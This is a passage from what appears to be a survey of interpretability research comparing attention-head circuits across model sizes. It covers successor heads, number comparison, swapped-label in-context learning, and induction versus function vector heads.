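The greater-than task involves another type of head that recurs across model sizes. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". To identify them, the researchers passed each item through the first MLP and then through a single head, and checked which item of the same sequence scored highest. They counted a head as a *successor head* if the correct successor scored highest for more than half of the items.

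They found such heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including members of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 families. The largest model is almost 400 times the size of the smallest, a much wider range than for the name task. In Pythia-1.4B, one head scored eight times as high as any other. That head also contributed the most to predicting the next number in each of 64 sampled real texts with numbered lists.

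These models also represent numbers in similar ways. Gould and colleagues broke down the input to the successor head in Pythia-1.4B into simpler directions and found ten that correspond to last digits. The direction for 2 is active for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "February" and "second". When they replaced the direction for 5 with the one for 7 in the representation of "fifth", the head produced "eighth". The same ten-part structure appeared in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 medium. Successor heads are one of the few cases with evidence of a shared encoding as well as a shared function.

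One exception is GPT-2 Large, where no head passes the test, although smaller models have one that does. If GPT-2 Large continues such sequences equally well, it must do so differently, perhaps by spreading the computation across several heads. The last-digit directions also failed to control the head's output for days of the week and letters of the alphabet. The head in Pythia-1.4B performs other tasks too, such as completing acronyms, so finding a successor head in two models does not show that it does all the same things in both.

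### Comparing two numbers

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models from several developers compare numbers in the same way. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six chose correctly between "Yes" and "No" at least 98% of the time.

The researchers took pairs of questions that differed only in the order of the two numbers, and patched the output of each head from the "Yes" version into the "No" version. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the "Yes" answer. They also plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, to see at which layer the activations for the two answers formed separate clusters.

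| Model | Strongest head is in | Effect of the two strongest heads | Answers separate at the input to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | layer 17 of 28 | 0.32 and 0.28 | layer 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | layer 24 of 36 | 0.37 and 0.20 | layer 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | layer 22 of 36 | 0.33 and 0.17 | layer 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 18 of 28 | 0.22 and 0.13 | layer 19 |
| Llama3-8B | layer 15 of 32 | 0.23 and 0.09 | layer 13 |
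| Gemma2-9B | layer 25 of 42 | 0.08 and 0.07 | layer 18 (partly) |

In all four Qwen models, the strongest head is about two-thirds of the way up the network, and the two answers separate immediately after it. This suggests that one or two heads write the result of the comparison into the residual stream. Adding or subtracting the direction these heads write shifted the model's answer roughly in proportion to the amount, and often reversed it.

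Bhardia and colleagues traced the circuit further in the Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 feeds both important heads in layer 24. One of these has the largest influence on a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other on a neuron that promotes "No". Qwen3-1.7B has a similar branching structure, but spread over more heads.

In Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, by contrast, the two answers are already separate before the strongest head, so that head probably passes on or amplifies a result computed by other components. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, since Llama3-8B is barely larger than Qwen2.5-7B. The training data or the models' design could explain it. *Architecture, Not Scale* links the concentration of circuits to the type of attention a model uses.

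The study's contrast between concentrated circuits in Qwen and spread-out ones in other models is less clear than its conclusion suggests, because by its own figures the strongest head stands out more in Llama3-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B. The layer at which the answers separate is better evidence for a difference, but the plots show only the two largest directions of variation. The answer could already be present in a direction with less variation, where a linear probe might find it. The Qwen models also come from two generations with different training, so this is not a strict comparison of sizes within one family, though that perhaps makes their agreement more impressive.

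### A task that small models cannot do

All these tasks are simple, and Tigges and colleagues chose theirs partly because small models could do them. The obvious next step is to study a harder task in a large model, but there may be no small model that behaves the same way on that task to compare the large one with.

This limit applies to *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied how Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. The version with 70 billion parameters picked the right letter 68% of the time. The versions with 1 and 7 billion got 25% and 26%, no better than guessing. The 7-billion model did somewhat better when scored on the text of the answers, so it seems to have known some of the answers but been unable to match them to their letters. Because the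 smaller models could not do the task, the study cannot show whether the mechanism stays the same across sizes.

The usual methods worked in a model as large as Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Just 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. Patching the activations of all 45 from one question into another was enough to transfer most of the model's ability to answer.

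The most important of these were the *correct-letter heads*. At the end of the prompt, other heads collect information about the right answer. The correct-letter heads then use it to attend to the matching letter, which they copy to the output. This resembles the last two steps of the name task, where the S-inhibition heads determine which name the name movers attend to and copy.

Lieberum and colleagues were less successful at explaining how these heads recognise the right letter. They could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, and these dimensions seemed to encode an item's place in a list, such as "second". Place in the list does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the labels also mattered. When the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance.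 With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the model did poorly and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

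## Sentiment labels swapped in the prompt

The film-review prompts in the first section use *in-context learning*, in which a model performs a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Swapping the labels in the examples shows whether a model relies more on how the prompt uses "positive" and "negative" or on what those words meant in training.

In several model families, larger models follow swapped labels more than smaller ones do. The most detailed study of the models' internals suggests that the balance between mechanisms shifts with size, rather than one mechanism replacing another, but it covers only one family and a narrow range of sizes.

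### The original experiment

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. They used seven tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of financial news, hate speech detection and spotting duplicate questions. They left one task, sorting questions into six types, out of the swapped-label test because there is no obvious way to swap its labels. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label.

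The researchers swapped a growing share of the example labels, from none to all, but kept scoring the answers against the original labels. When all the labels are swapped, a model that follows them perfectly would therefore score 0%, and one that guesses at random would score 50%.

| Models | Average accuracy with all labels swapped |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (InstructGPT) | 22.5%, down from 90.3% with ordinary labels |
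| PaLM | as low as 31% |
| GPT-3, all sizes | about 50% |
| Flan-PaLM, all sizes | no lower than about 50% |
| Small models in general | mostly 50% or above |

PaLM is the most useful family here because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) differ only in size. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues had to assume which were larger.

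The GPT-3 result complicates the claim that the ability comes with size. The largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion parameters, yet its accuracy only fell to chance, so training must matter as well as size. Wei and colleagues counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which makes the claim that only large models override the meaning of labels partly circular.

Flan-PaLM is PaLM trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. This *instruction tuning* made the models less likely to follow swapped labels. It does not always prevent a reversal, though, because text-davinci-002, which did reverse its answers, also belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models.

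In a second test, the researchers replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, so that negative reviews became "foo" and positive ones "bar". A model can't rely on the meaning of these labels, so it has to learn the mapping from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above chance at 540 billion. At 8 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 percentage points. Instruction tuning therefore seems to improve learning from examples and also strengthen the influence of label meanings.

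The "foo" and "bar" test also gives a first hint about mechanism. On the easier tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews, even small models beat chance with unrelated labels, so they can learn a mapping from examples to some degree. Unrelated labels were easier than swapped ones almost everywhere, probably because they have no earlier meaning that conflicts with the mapping. A small model that answers "positive" despite swapped examples may have learned the mapping but given it too little weight. Wei and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they could not test this, and they left open why size has this effect.

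### A theory based on limited capacity

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed that a small model has room for only the most important features of its input, while a larger model also uses less important ones and so picks up more of the noise in a prompt. They proved versions of this for two very simple transformers.

The first learns linear regression. Each example in a prompt is a list of $d$ numbers, $x_i$, with a label $y_i$ that is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are different for every prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples before it can predict the label of a new input $x_q$. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, and it omits the step that normally makes attention weights add up to one. After training, its prediction from $M$ examples has the form

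$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top} U x_q$$

where the matrix $U$ combines the head's queries and keys. An example's label counts for more when its input resembles the new input, and $U$ determines which features matter for the resemblance. Shi and colleagues measured the model's size by the rank $r$ of $U$, which is the number of independent directions along which the head can compare inputs.

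They proved that the best model of rank $r$ uses only the $r$ directions in which the inputs vary most. It gives those directions the same weights as the best full-rank model does, so the small model is the large one with the other directions removed.

They then added random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels in the prompt. Suppose the true label depends only on the top $r$ directions, so that a model of rank $r$ already covers everything useful. If the training prompts were long enough, a larger model of rank $r'$ has an expected squared error that is higher by about

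$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\left(S + \sigma^2\right)$$

where $S$ is the variance of the true labels. With 16 examples, for instance, eight superfluous directions add an error of half of $S + \sigma^2$. The larger model does worse even without label noise, because in a small sample some irrelevant features will correlate with the labels by chance. If the task does depend on the extra directions, there is a trade-off, since the larger model captures more of the signal as well as more of the noise.

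The second transformer has several attention heads, and its size is the number of heads. It learns a nonlinear task in which the label depends on whether two hidden features agree. Here too, the best small model is part of the best large one. When two of eight features are important, the small model needs four heads and the large one needs eight, and the small model picks up half as much noise.

This explains well why larger models might be more sensitive to unreliable examples, but not why they follow a complete swap. The noise in the theory is random and averages out to zero, whereas a complete swap changes every label consistently. In the regression model, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels in the prompt, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction exactly, whatever the rank. The smallest model therefore follows a complete swap as closely as the largest. In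 the second model, the positive and negative versions of each head come in matched pairs, and reversing every label leaves the prediction unchanged at both sizes. Neither model has anything that corresponds to the meaning of the word "positive", which competes with the examples in a real language model.

Shi and colleagues also repeated the swapped-label test on five tasks with Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. As the share of swapped labels grew, small models mostly stayed at or above chance, while large ones lost more accuracy. To look for the proposed cause, the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence into film-review prompts. Attention in the final layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 went mainly to the relevant text, while in the 70-billion-parameter version it went to both the relevant text and the inserted sentence. This fits the theory, but the researchers only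 compared attention patterns in two models and did not intervene to test whether the extra attention changed any answers.

### Label words as a memory

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Label Words are Anchors* that information about each example gathers at its label word in the early layers, and that the model uses this information for the final prediction. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) examined prompts with the labels "foo" and "bar" in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* When they reversed the labels, the answer changed mainly because attention shifted in the heads that promote each of the two words.

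Gao and Gao (2026) give a much fuller account in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They used three base models (models without instruction tuning): Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. A typical prompt contains up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, and ends with a new sentence and an arrow. They measured behaviour by the *margin*, which is how far the correct label's log-probability exceeds the wrong label's. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms, so a margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

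The circuit works like a small lookup table stored at the label words. The following figures are for Qwen3-4B unless stated otherwise.

1. The residual stream at each label word is a *slot*, which holds two things. The *value* is the label itself, such as "foo". The *key* is the class of the sentence before it, such as a complaint.
2. About twenty *writer heads* in the middle layers attend from the label word back to its sentence and write the key into the slot.
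3. At the final arrow, the model represents the class of the new sentence. About ninety *reader heads* in the upper layers compare this class with the keys, attend to the slots that match and copy their labels.
4. A *gate* determines whether the readers copy anything. It is a direction in the residual stream that indicates whether any label in the prompt has occurred twice. If none has, the readers put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt and contribute little to the answer.
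5. About two dozen *brake heads* lower the score of the most recent label. They resemble the copy suppression heads in the previous section.

Gao and Gao used patching to separate the effects of keys and values. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the effect on the answer came mostly through the values at the label words. When they replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats, and patching only the keys at the label words in the reader layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length had almost no effect, so the key seems to record the class and not the particular sentence.

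The readers and brakes work as groups. Ablating twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers made no real difference. No single reader accounted for more than 0.09 nats. Ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but the model then favoured whichever label came last. The brakes seem to correct the readers' tendency to attend more to recent examples.

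The gate helps explain why the number of examples matters. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

The three models share the main steps of this computation but carry them out differently. In Llama, for example, the gate is much weaker. When no label repeated, Llama still produced a label in 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen.

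### Separating the examples from the meaning

To apply this to swapped labels, Gao and Gao wrote each prompt in two versions, one with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food" and one with the same labels exchanged. In both versions, they counted the label that the examples supported as correct. Half the sum of the two margins is then the part that follows the examples, $R$, and half the difference is the part that follows the meaning of the words, $P$:

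$$M_{\text{ordinary}} = R + P \qquad M_{\text{swapped}} = R - P$$

With ordinary labels the two parts add up, and with swapped labels they oppose each other. A model follows the swap on average when $R$ is larger than $P$.

Any pair of margins can be split in this way, so the formula alone does not show that two mechanisms exist. Ablations in the models of 3 to 4 billion parameters provide better evidence. The readers and brakes carry $R$ but not $P$. Removing most of the MLPs led to a drop of 3.8 nats with meaningful labels and 1.1 nats with arbitrary symbols, which suggests that $P$ depends heavily on MLPs.

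Meaningful labels also involved more heads than invented ones. The circuit that Gao and Gao found with invented labels preserved only a quarter to a half of $R$ when the labels were ordinary words. In Qwen3-4B, they had to enlarge it to 189 heads, about a sixth of the model's total, to recover nearly all of $R$.

### The same parts at four sizes

Gao and Gao then studied Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In each, they ablated the heads in roughly the upper half of the network one at a time and recorded which ones lowered or raised the margin. The figures below are in nats, except for the ratio and the head counts.

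| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, ordinary labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, swapped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the examples ($R$) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows the meaning ($P$) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Ratio of $P$ to $R$ | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Number of readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Summed effect of the readers | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
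| Number of heads that hold down $P$ | 23 | 24 | 54 | 74 |
| Summed effect of these heads | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

All four models have readers, brakes and a gate. In the smallest model, the examples and the meaning of the labels affect the answer almost equally, so when the labels are swapped, the two answers are about equally likely. Both effects grow with model size, but the effect of the examples grows faster. In the largest model, the odds are nearly three to one in favour of the swapped label.

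The gate does not account for the trend. Gao and Gao fitted the gate direction separately in each model and added it to prompts in which no label repeated. This raised the margin by 1.75 nats in the smallest model, 1.11 in the largest, and less in the models between them. Removing the gate from prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin at every size, but again the effect did not change steadily with size.

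They attribute the trend mainly to the brakes that hold down the meaning of the words, because the summed effect of these heads rises along with the swapped-label margin. But the summed effect of the readers also rises at every step, and the brakes' effect grows no faster than $P$, the part it opposes. It is 1.6 times as large as $P$ in the smallest model and 1.4 times in the largest. With only four models, in which nearly everything gets stronger with size, it is difficult to tell which change is responsible. The numbers of heads are even harder to compare, because the search covered 288 heads in the two smaller models and 640 in the two larger ones.

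The two smaller models, which both have 28 layers, share nine reader positions and have the same strongest brake, head 7 in layer 22. The two larger models, which both have 36 layers, have the same five strongest readers and the same five strongest brakes. These matches were unexpected because, as Trott points out, the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Gao and Gao could not tell whether the cause was the models' starting weights, the order of the training data or something about the task.

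### Rebalancing or replacement?

These results suggest that the change within Qwen3 is rebalancing. The larger models use the same kinds of parts as the smaller ones, but in different proportions. The study does well on several points from the checklist in the second section, since it compares models from one family using one method, intervenes on the components, and uses inputs on which the two ways of answering disagree. It has only one training run per size, but the proportions shift steadily across all four sizes.

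The main gap is in the part that follows the meaning of the words. Gao and Gao traced how the examples affect the answer, but they mostly showed only that the meaning is handled outside their circuit. A larger model could compute it differently, and we could not tell from $P$. They also checked the circuit itself less fully at 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, where they covered the readers, brakes and gate. At 4 billion, they also checked the writers and the contents of the slots.

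A more convincing test would be to strengthen parts a small model already has and see whether it then follows swapped labels. Gao and Gao did something similar in the 4-billion model with invented labels. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.25 to 0.40 nats, while doubling three random heads had little effect. If the same intervention made the 0.6-billion model follow swapped labels, that would be direct evidence that the small model has the parts it needs but they are too weak.

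In another model family, OLMo-2, the smaller model lacks a part altogether. Gao and Gao examined versions of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models saved during training. Both models learned early on to copy a repeated label. The larger one later developed readers that match labels to the class of a sentence, but the smaller one never did, even after 4 trillion tokens. The smaller model also never learned the task, so this is not a case of one behaviour with two mechanisms. The Qwen3 result may therefore not hold for small models in general.

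When the prompt contradicts a memorised fact, larger models can be less likely than smaller ones to follow the prompt, the reverse of the trend with swapped labels. Heads other than readers may also matter more in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot performance depends mainly on *function vector heads*, which encode the task, and that this is especially true in larger models.

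Instruction tuning seems to change the proportions less than model size does. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, $R$ rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats and $P$ from 2.52 to 6.75. Both grew about two and a half times, so their ratio barely changed. The heads found in the base model still carried 79% of $R$. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning strengthens both influences, though in Flan-PaLM it strengthened the influence of the labels' meaning more.

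### Is there a size threshold?

If models of every size have the same parts, there may be no particular size at which they become able to follow swapped labels. However, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) concluded that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot redefine what labels mean. It tested eight models in this range on eight tasks, with up to eight examples, and reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

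The override rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, and these always differ. A model of any size that followed every swap would still score zero.

The study also reports a more informative measure, *prompt alignment*, which is the share of answers that match the swapped label. With eight swapped examples, it was 52.6% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews. On a task with two labels, every answer that is wrong by the original labels matches the swapped one, so prompt alignment for the other models can be calculated from the accuracies the study gives.

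| Model | Correct with 8 ordinary examples | Follows the swap with 8 swapped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 52.6% |
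| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 62.6% |

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B follows the swapped labels more often than not, though it is far smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that only reached chance in 2023. The three Gemma models show no steady trend with size. But some of the 1-billion-parameter model's apparent label-following must be ordinary error, since it gets 16% of the reviews wrong even when the examples are labelled correctly.

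All these models were still changing their answers as the number of examples grew. The base Llama model followed the swap in 17% of cases with two examples, 34% with four and 63% with eight. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples in their two-label prompts. The results with eight examples are therefore weak evidence of what these models would do with more.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found some ability to follow swapped labels in even smaller models. They tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: three transformers, two state-space models (which process text without attention) and two hybrids. In each task they consistently replaced the correct label with one of the wrong ones, and scored answers against the new labels. All seven models did better with these examples than with none, and the models with attention gained most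 from additional examples.

This shows that models near 1 billion parameters can learn from swapped labels, but not that they usually give the new label. Without examples, a model would presumably give the original labels and score badly against the new ones, so it could improve a good deal and still give the original label most of the time.

A Bayesian model by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, suggests how the number of examples and the strength of earlier meanings might combine. It treats the examples as evidence that gradually outweighs what the model would otherwise assume. If $b$ is the log-odds of the new behaviour before any examples, then after $N$ examples the log-odds are

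$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each model and task. If the new behaviour starts out unlikely, $b$ is negative. The probability at first rises slowly, then quickly as the sum passes zero, and finally levels off.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on prompts that lead a model to adopt a persona, but also on financial news with its three sentiment labels permuted. The model they used, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, adopted the new labels but needed many more examples than for the personas. In the persona tests, a 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers after only a few examples, sooner than the smaller models. They did not report a comparison of model sizes for swapped labels.

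The formula resembles Gao and Gao's division of the margin, in which the effects of the examples and of the labels' meaning also add up on a logarithmic scale. The formula describes behaviour and cannot show that the heads work this way. But if the two effects do add up, a size threshold could depend on how many examples the experimenter uses. A small model might need more examples before the swapped label becomes the more likely answer.

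Accuracy can also make a gradual change look sudden. In Qwen3, the average swapped-label margin rises smoothly from just below zero to just above one nat. Accuracy depends only on whether each margin is above or below zero, so many answers can switch at once when their margins cross zero.

### When labels override an answer the model already has

The labels in a prompt can also override meaning in small models. In *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), the prompt gives eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and the model then has to label a description of a dog. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples used both labels equally often.

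Liu looked for the correct answer, "dog", inside the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" scored higher than "cat" in nearly every case, whether the examples were all "cat" or balanced. When the examples were all "cat", the share of cases in which "dog" scored higher fell to zero by layer 14. Liu concluded that the model encodes the correct answer in its middle layers and overrides it in the upper ones.

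Patching supports the second half of this account. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of three layers from a run with balanced examples into a run with one-sided examples. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the same as in the balanced run. In the Llama model, patching five layers recovered 89% of the difference.

The evidence that the model has already worked out the correct answer is weaker. All the descriptions in this measurement were of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured the word "dog" regardless of the description would have given the same result. Answering "cat" may also be reasonable, since eight identical labels suggest that the task is to give that label every time.

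Liu therefore also tried examples whose labels varied among five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". In the four models tested, these five words together received 42 to 67% of the probability, while "dog" received less than 0.2%. The models seem to restrict their answers to labels that occur in the prompt.

This restriction would not help a model handle swapped sentiment labels, because "positive" and "negative" both occur in the prompt. The model still has to choose between them, and the usual meanings of the words can compete with the mapping in the examples. That may be why a 1-billion-parameter model can stop answering "dog" entirely after eight examples but still label most good reviews "positive" when the examples label them "negative".

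## Learning a task from examples: copying heads and task-encoding heads

Most few-shot prompts contain no conflict like the swapped labels in the previous section. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model only has to work out the task and do it. Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head that could make this possible. *Induction heads* copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Function vector heads* carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite".

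The most thorough comparison found that copying heads and function vector heads, which encode the task, matter about equally in the smallest model tested, while larger models depend mainly on function vector heads. Reliance on function vector heads therefore seems to grow with model size. But part of the earlier disagreement about these heads arose because researchers were measuring two different behaviours and calling them by the same name.

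### How an induction head copies

In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head predicts "sat" with the help of a head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and records what that token was. The position of "sat" now holds the information that the previous token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position whose previous token was "cat", and so attends to "sat".
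3. The induction head copies "sat" to the output, which raises its logit.

The procedure works for any tokens, including nonsense, so researchers can use random text to find these heads. Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. The induction score of a head is

$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that the head pays, from the $i$-th token of the second copy, to the token that came next in the first copy. A head that always puts 80% of its attention in the right place scores 0.8.

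### The case for induction heads in 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by comparing the loss (prediction error) at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. A model that uses context well should have a lower loss at the 500th.

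In models with more than one layer, this ability improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also happened at that time. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability.

The researchers warned that their evidence became weaker as models grew, and rated it as follows:

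| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Their argument for large models relied partly on the fact that many measurements changed smoothly with size. The simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same, but it could still have changed.

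### Heads that encode the task

Two research groups later found that when a model processes a few-shot prompt, its activations contain a compact representation of the task, now known as a *function vector*. Researchers compute it by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts for the same task, then summing the averages. Adding the vector for an antonym task to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples can make the model produce antonyms.

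To identify the heads involved, Yin and Steinhardt first recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might read "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The function vector score is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer, here "dirty":

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output replaced}) - P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

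If the replacement raises the probability from 10% to 25%, the head's score is 0.15. This score measures the effect of an intervention, whereas the induction score only measures where a head attends.

### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The smallest had 70 million parameters. In each model, they counted the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%.

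The groups are mostly distinct, but heads in one tend to score high on the measure used to identify the other. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore remove some that also encode the task.

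The researchers addressed this with *ablation with exclusion*. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by function vector score, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the model on 19 tasks, such as translating from French and capitalising a word's second letter. Each prompt contained ten examples, and the researchers had not used any of these tasks to score the heads.

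In a model with 70 million parameters, removing induction heads and removing function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The difference between the two effects grew with model size. Above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping function vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, but removing function vector heads while keeping induction heads still caused a large drop.

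Yin and Steinhardt concluded that mechanisms may not be universal across model sizes. Since the larger models contain both kinds of head, the change looks more like a shift in their relative importance than one kind replacing the other. The scores don't explain this change, because induction scores were similar at all sizes and function vector scores showed no clear trend.

The result for the smallest model is the least certain. Pythia-70M has only 48 attention heads, so the top 2% is about one head, compared with about 20 in Pythia-6.9B. Sparing one head may not protect much of the task-encoding mechanism if several heads encode the task together. Pythia-70M also had very low function vector scores, and the researchers suggested that it may be too small to develop task-encoding heads. The widening gap across larger models is better evidence of a shift than the Pythia-70M result, though the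 study had no baseline from repeated training runs.

### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their conclusion differs from earlier ones. The most important, in their view, is that earlier researchers often used a different measure of in-context learning. Those researchers also did not separate out heads that scored high for both copying and task encoding, and they sometimes studied only small models.

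Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between two positions in ordinary text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with examples. When Yin and Steinhardt also measured the loss difference, they found the reverse of their accuracy result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, though this gap shrank as model size increased.

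Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, which helps explain the result. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in its training text by matching an earlier pair of tokens. When they measured the loss difference only at positions where such copying could not give the right answer, the sudden improvement early in training disappeared.

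The loss difference can even fall while few-shot learning improves. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) saw this while training their own models. Predictions improved at both positions, but more at the early one, so the difference shrank.

The choice of measure can therefore make the mechanism appear to change with scale. Suppose one team uses the loss difference in a small model and finds that induction heads matter most, while another uses few-shot accuracy in a large model and finds that function vector heads do. The two models would appear to use different mechanisms even if they worked in the same way. The shift that Yin and Steinhardt found does not have this problem, because they applied the same measure to every model.

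Their result also leaves part of the original hypothesis untested. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models might complete patterns in a "fuzzy" way, by matching tokens that are similar but not identical. A score based on repeated random tokens can miss heads that match only in this way, such as the reader heads in the previous section, which match tokens by class.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads of this broader kind in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These *concept induction heads* copy the meaning of a whole word, while ordinary induction heads copy one token at a time. When the researchers removed the ordinary induction heads from Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate a list of words. When asked to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead. Removing the concept induction heads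 made the model worse at translating words and giving their synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying.

### Other evidence on the shift with size

Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations on new models with reference sizes of 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion, removing function vector heads again harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads harmed the loss difference more. These results support the distinction between the two measures, but they are a weaker test of the trend with size because the researchers trained their models on different amounts of data, and the largest on a different mixture.

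They also found that the balance can change without a change in depth. One of their 3-billion-scale models began training with four layers and grew to 36 as the researchers repeatedly duplicated its middle layers. Another ran the same block of eight layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than a standard 36-layer model did. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads were descended from just two heads in the original four layers. The comparison uses a single training run of each design, but it suggests that how a model acquires its depth can matter as well as its size.

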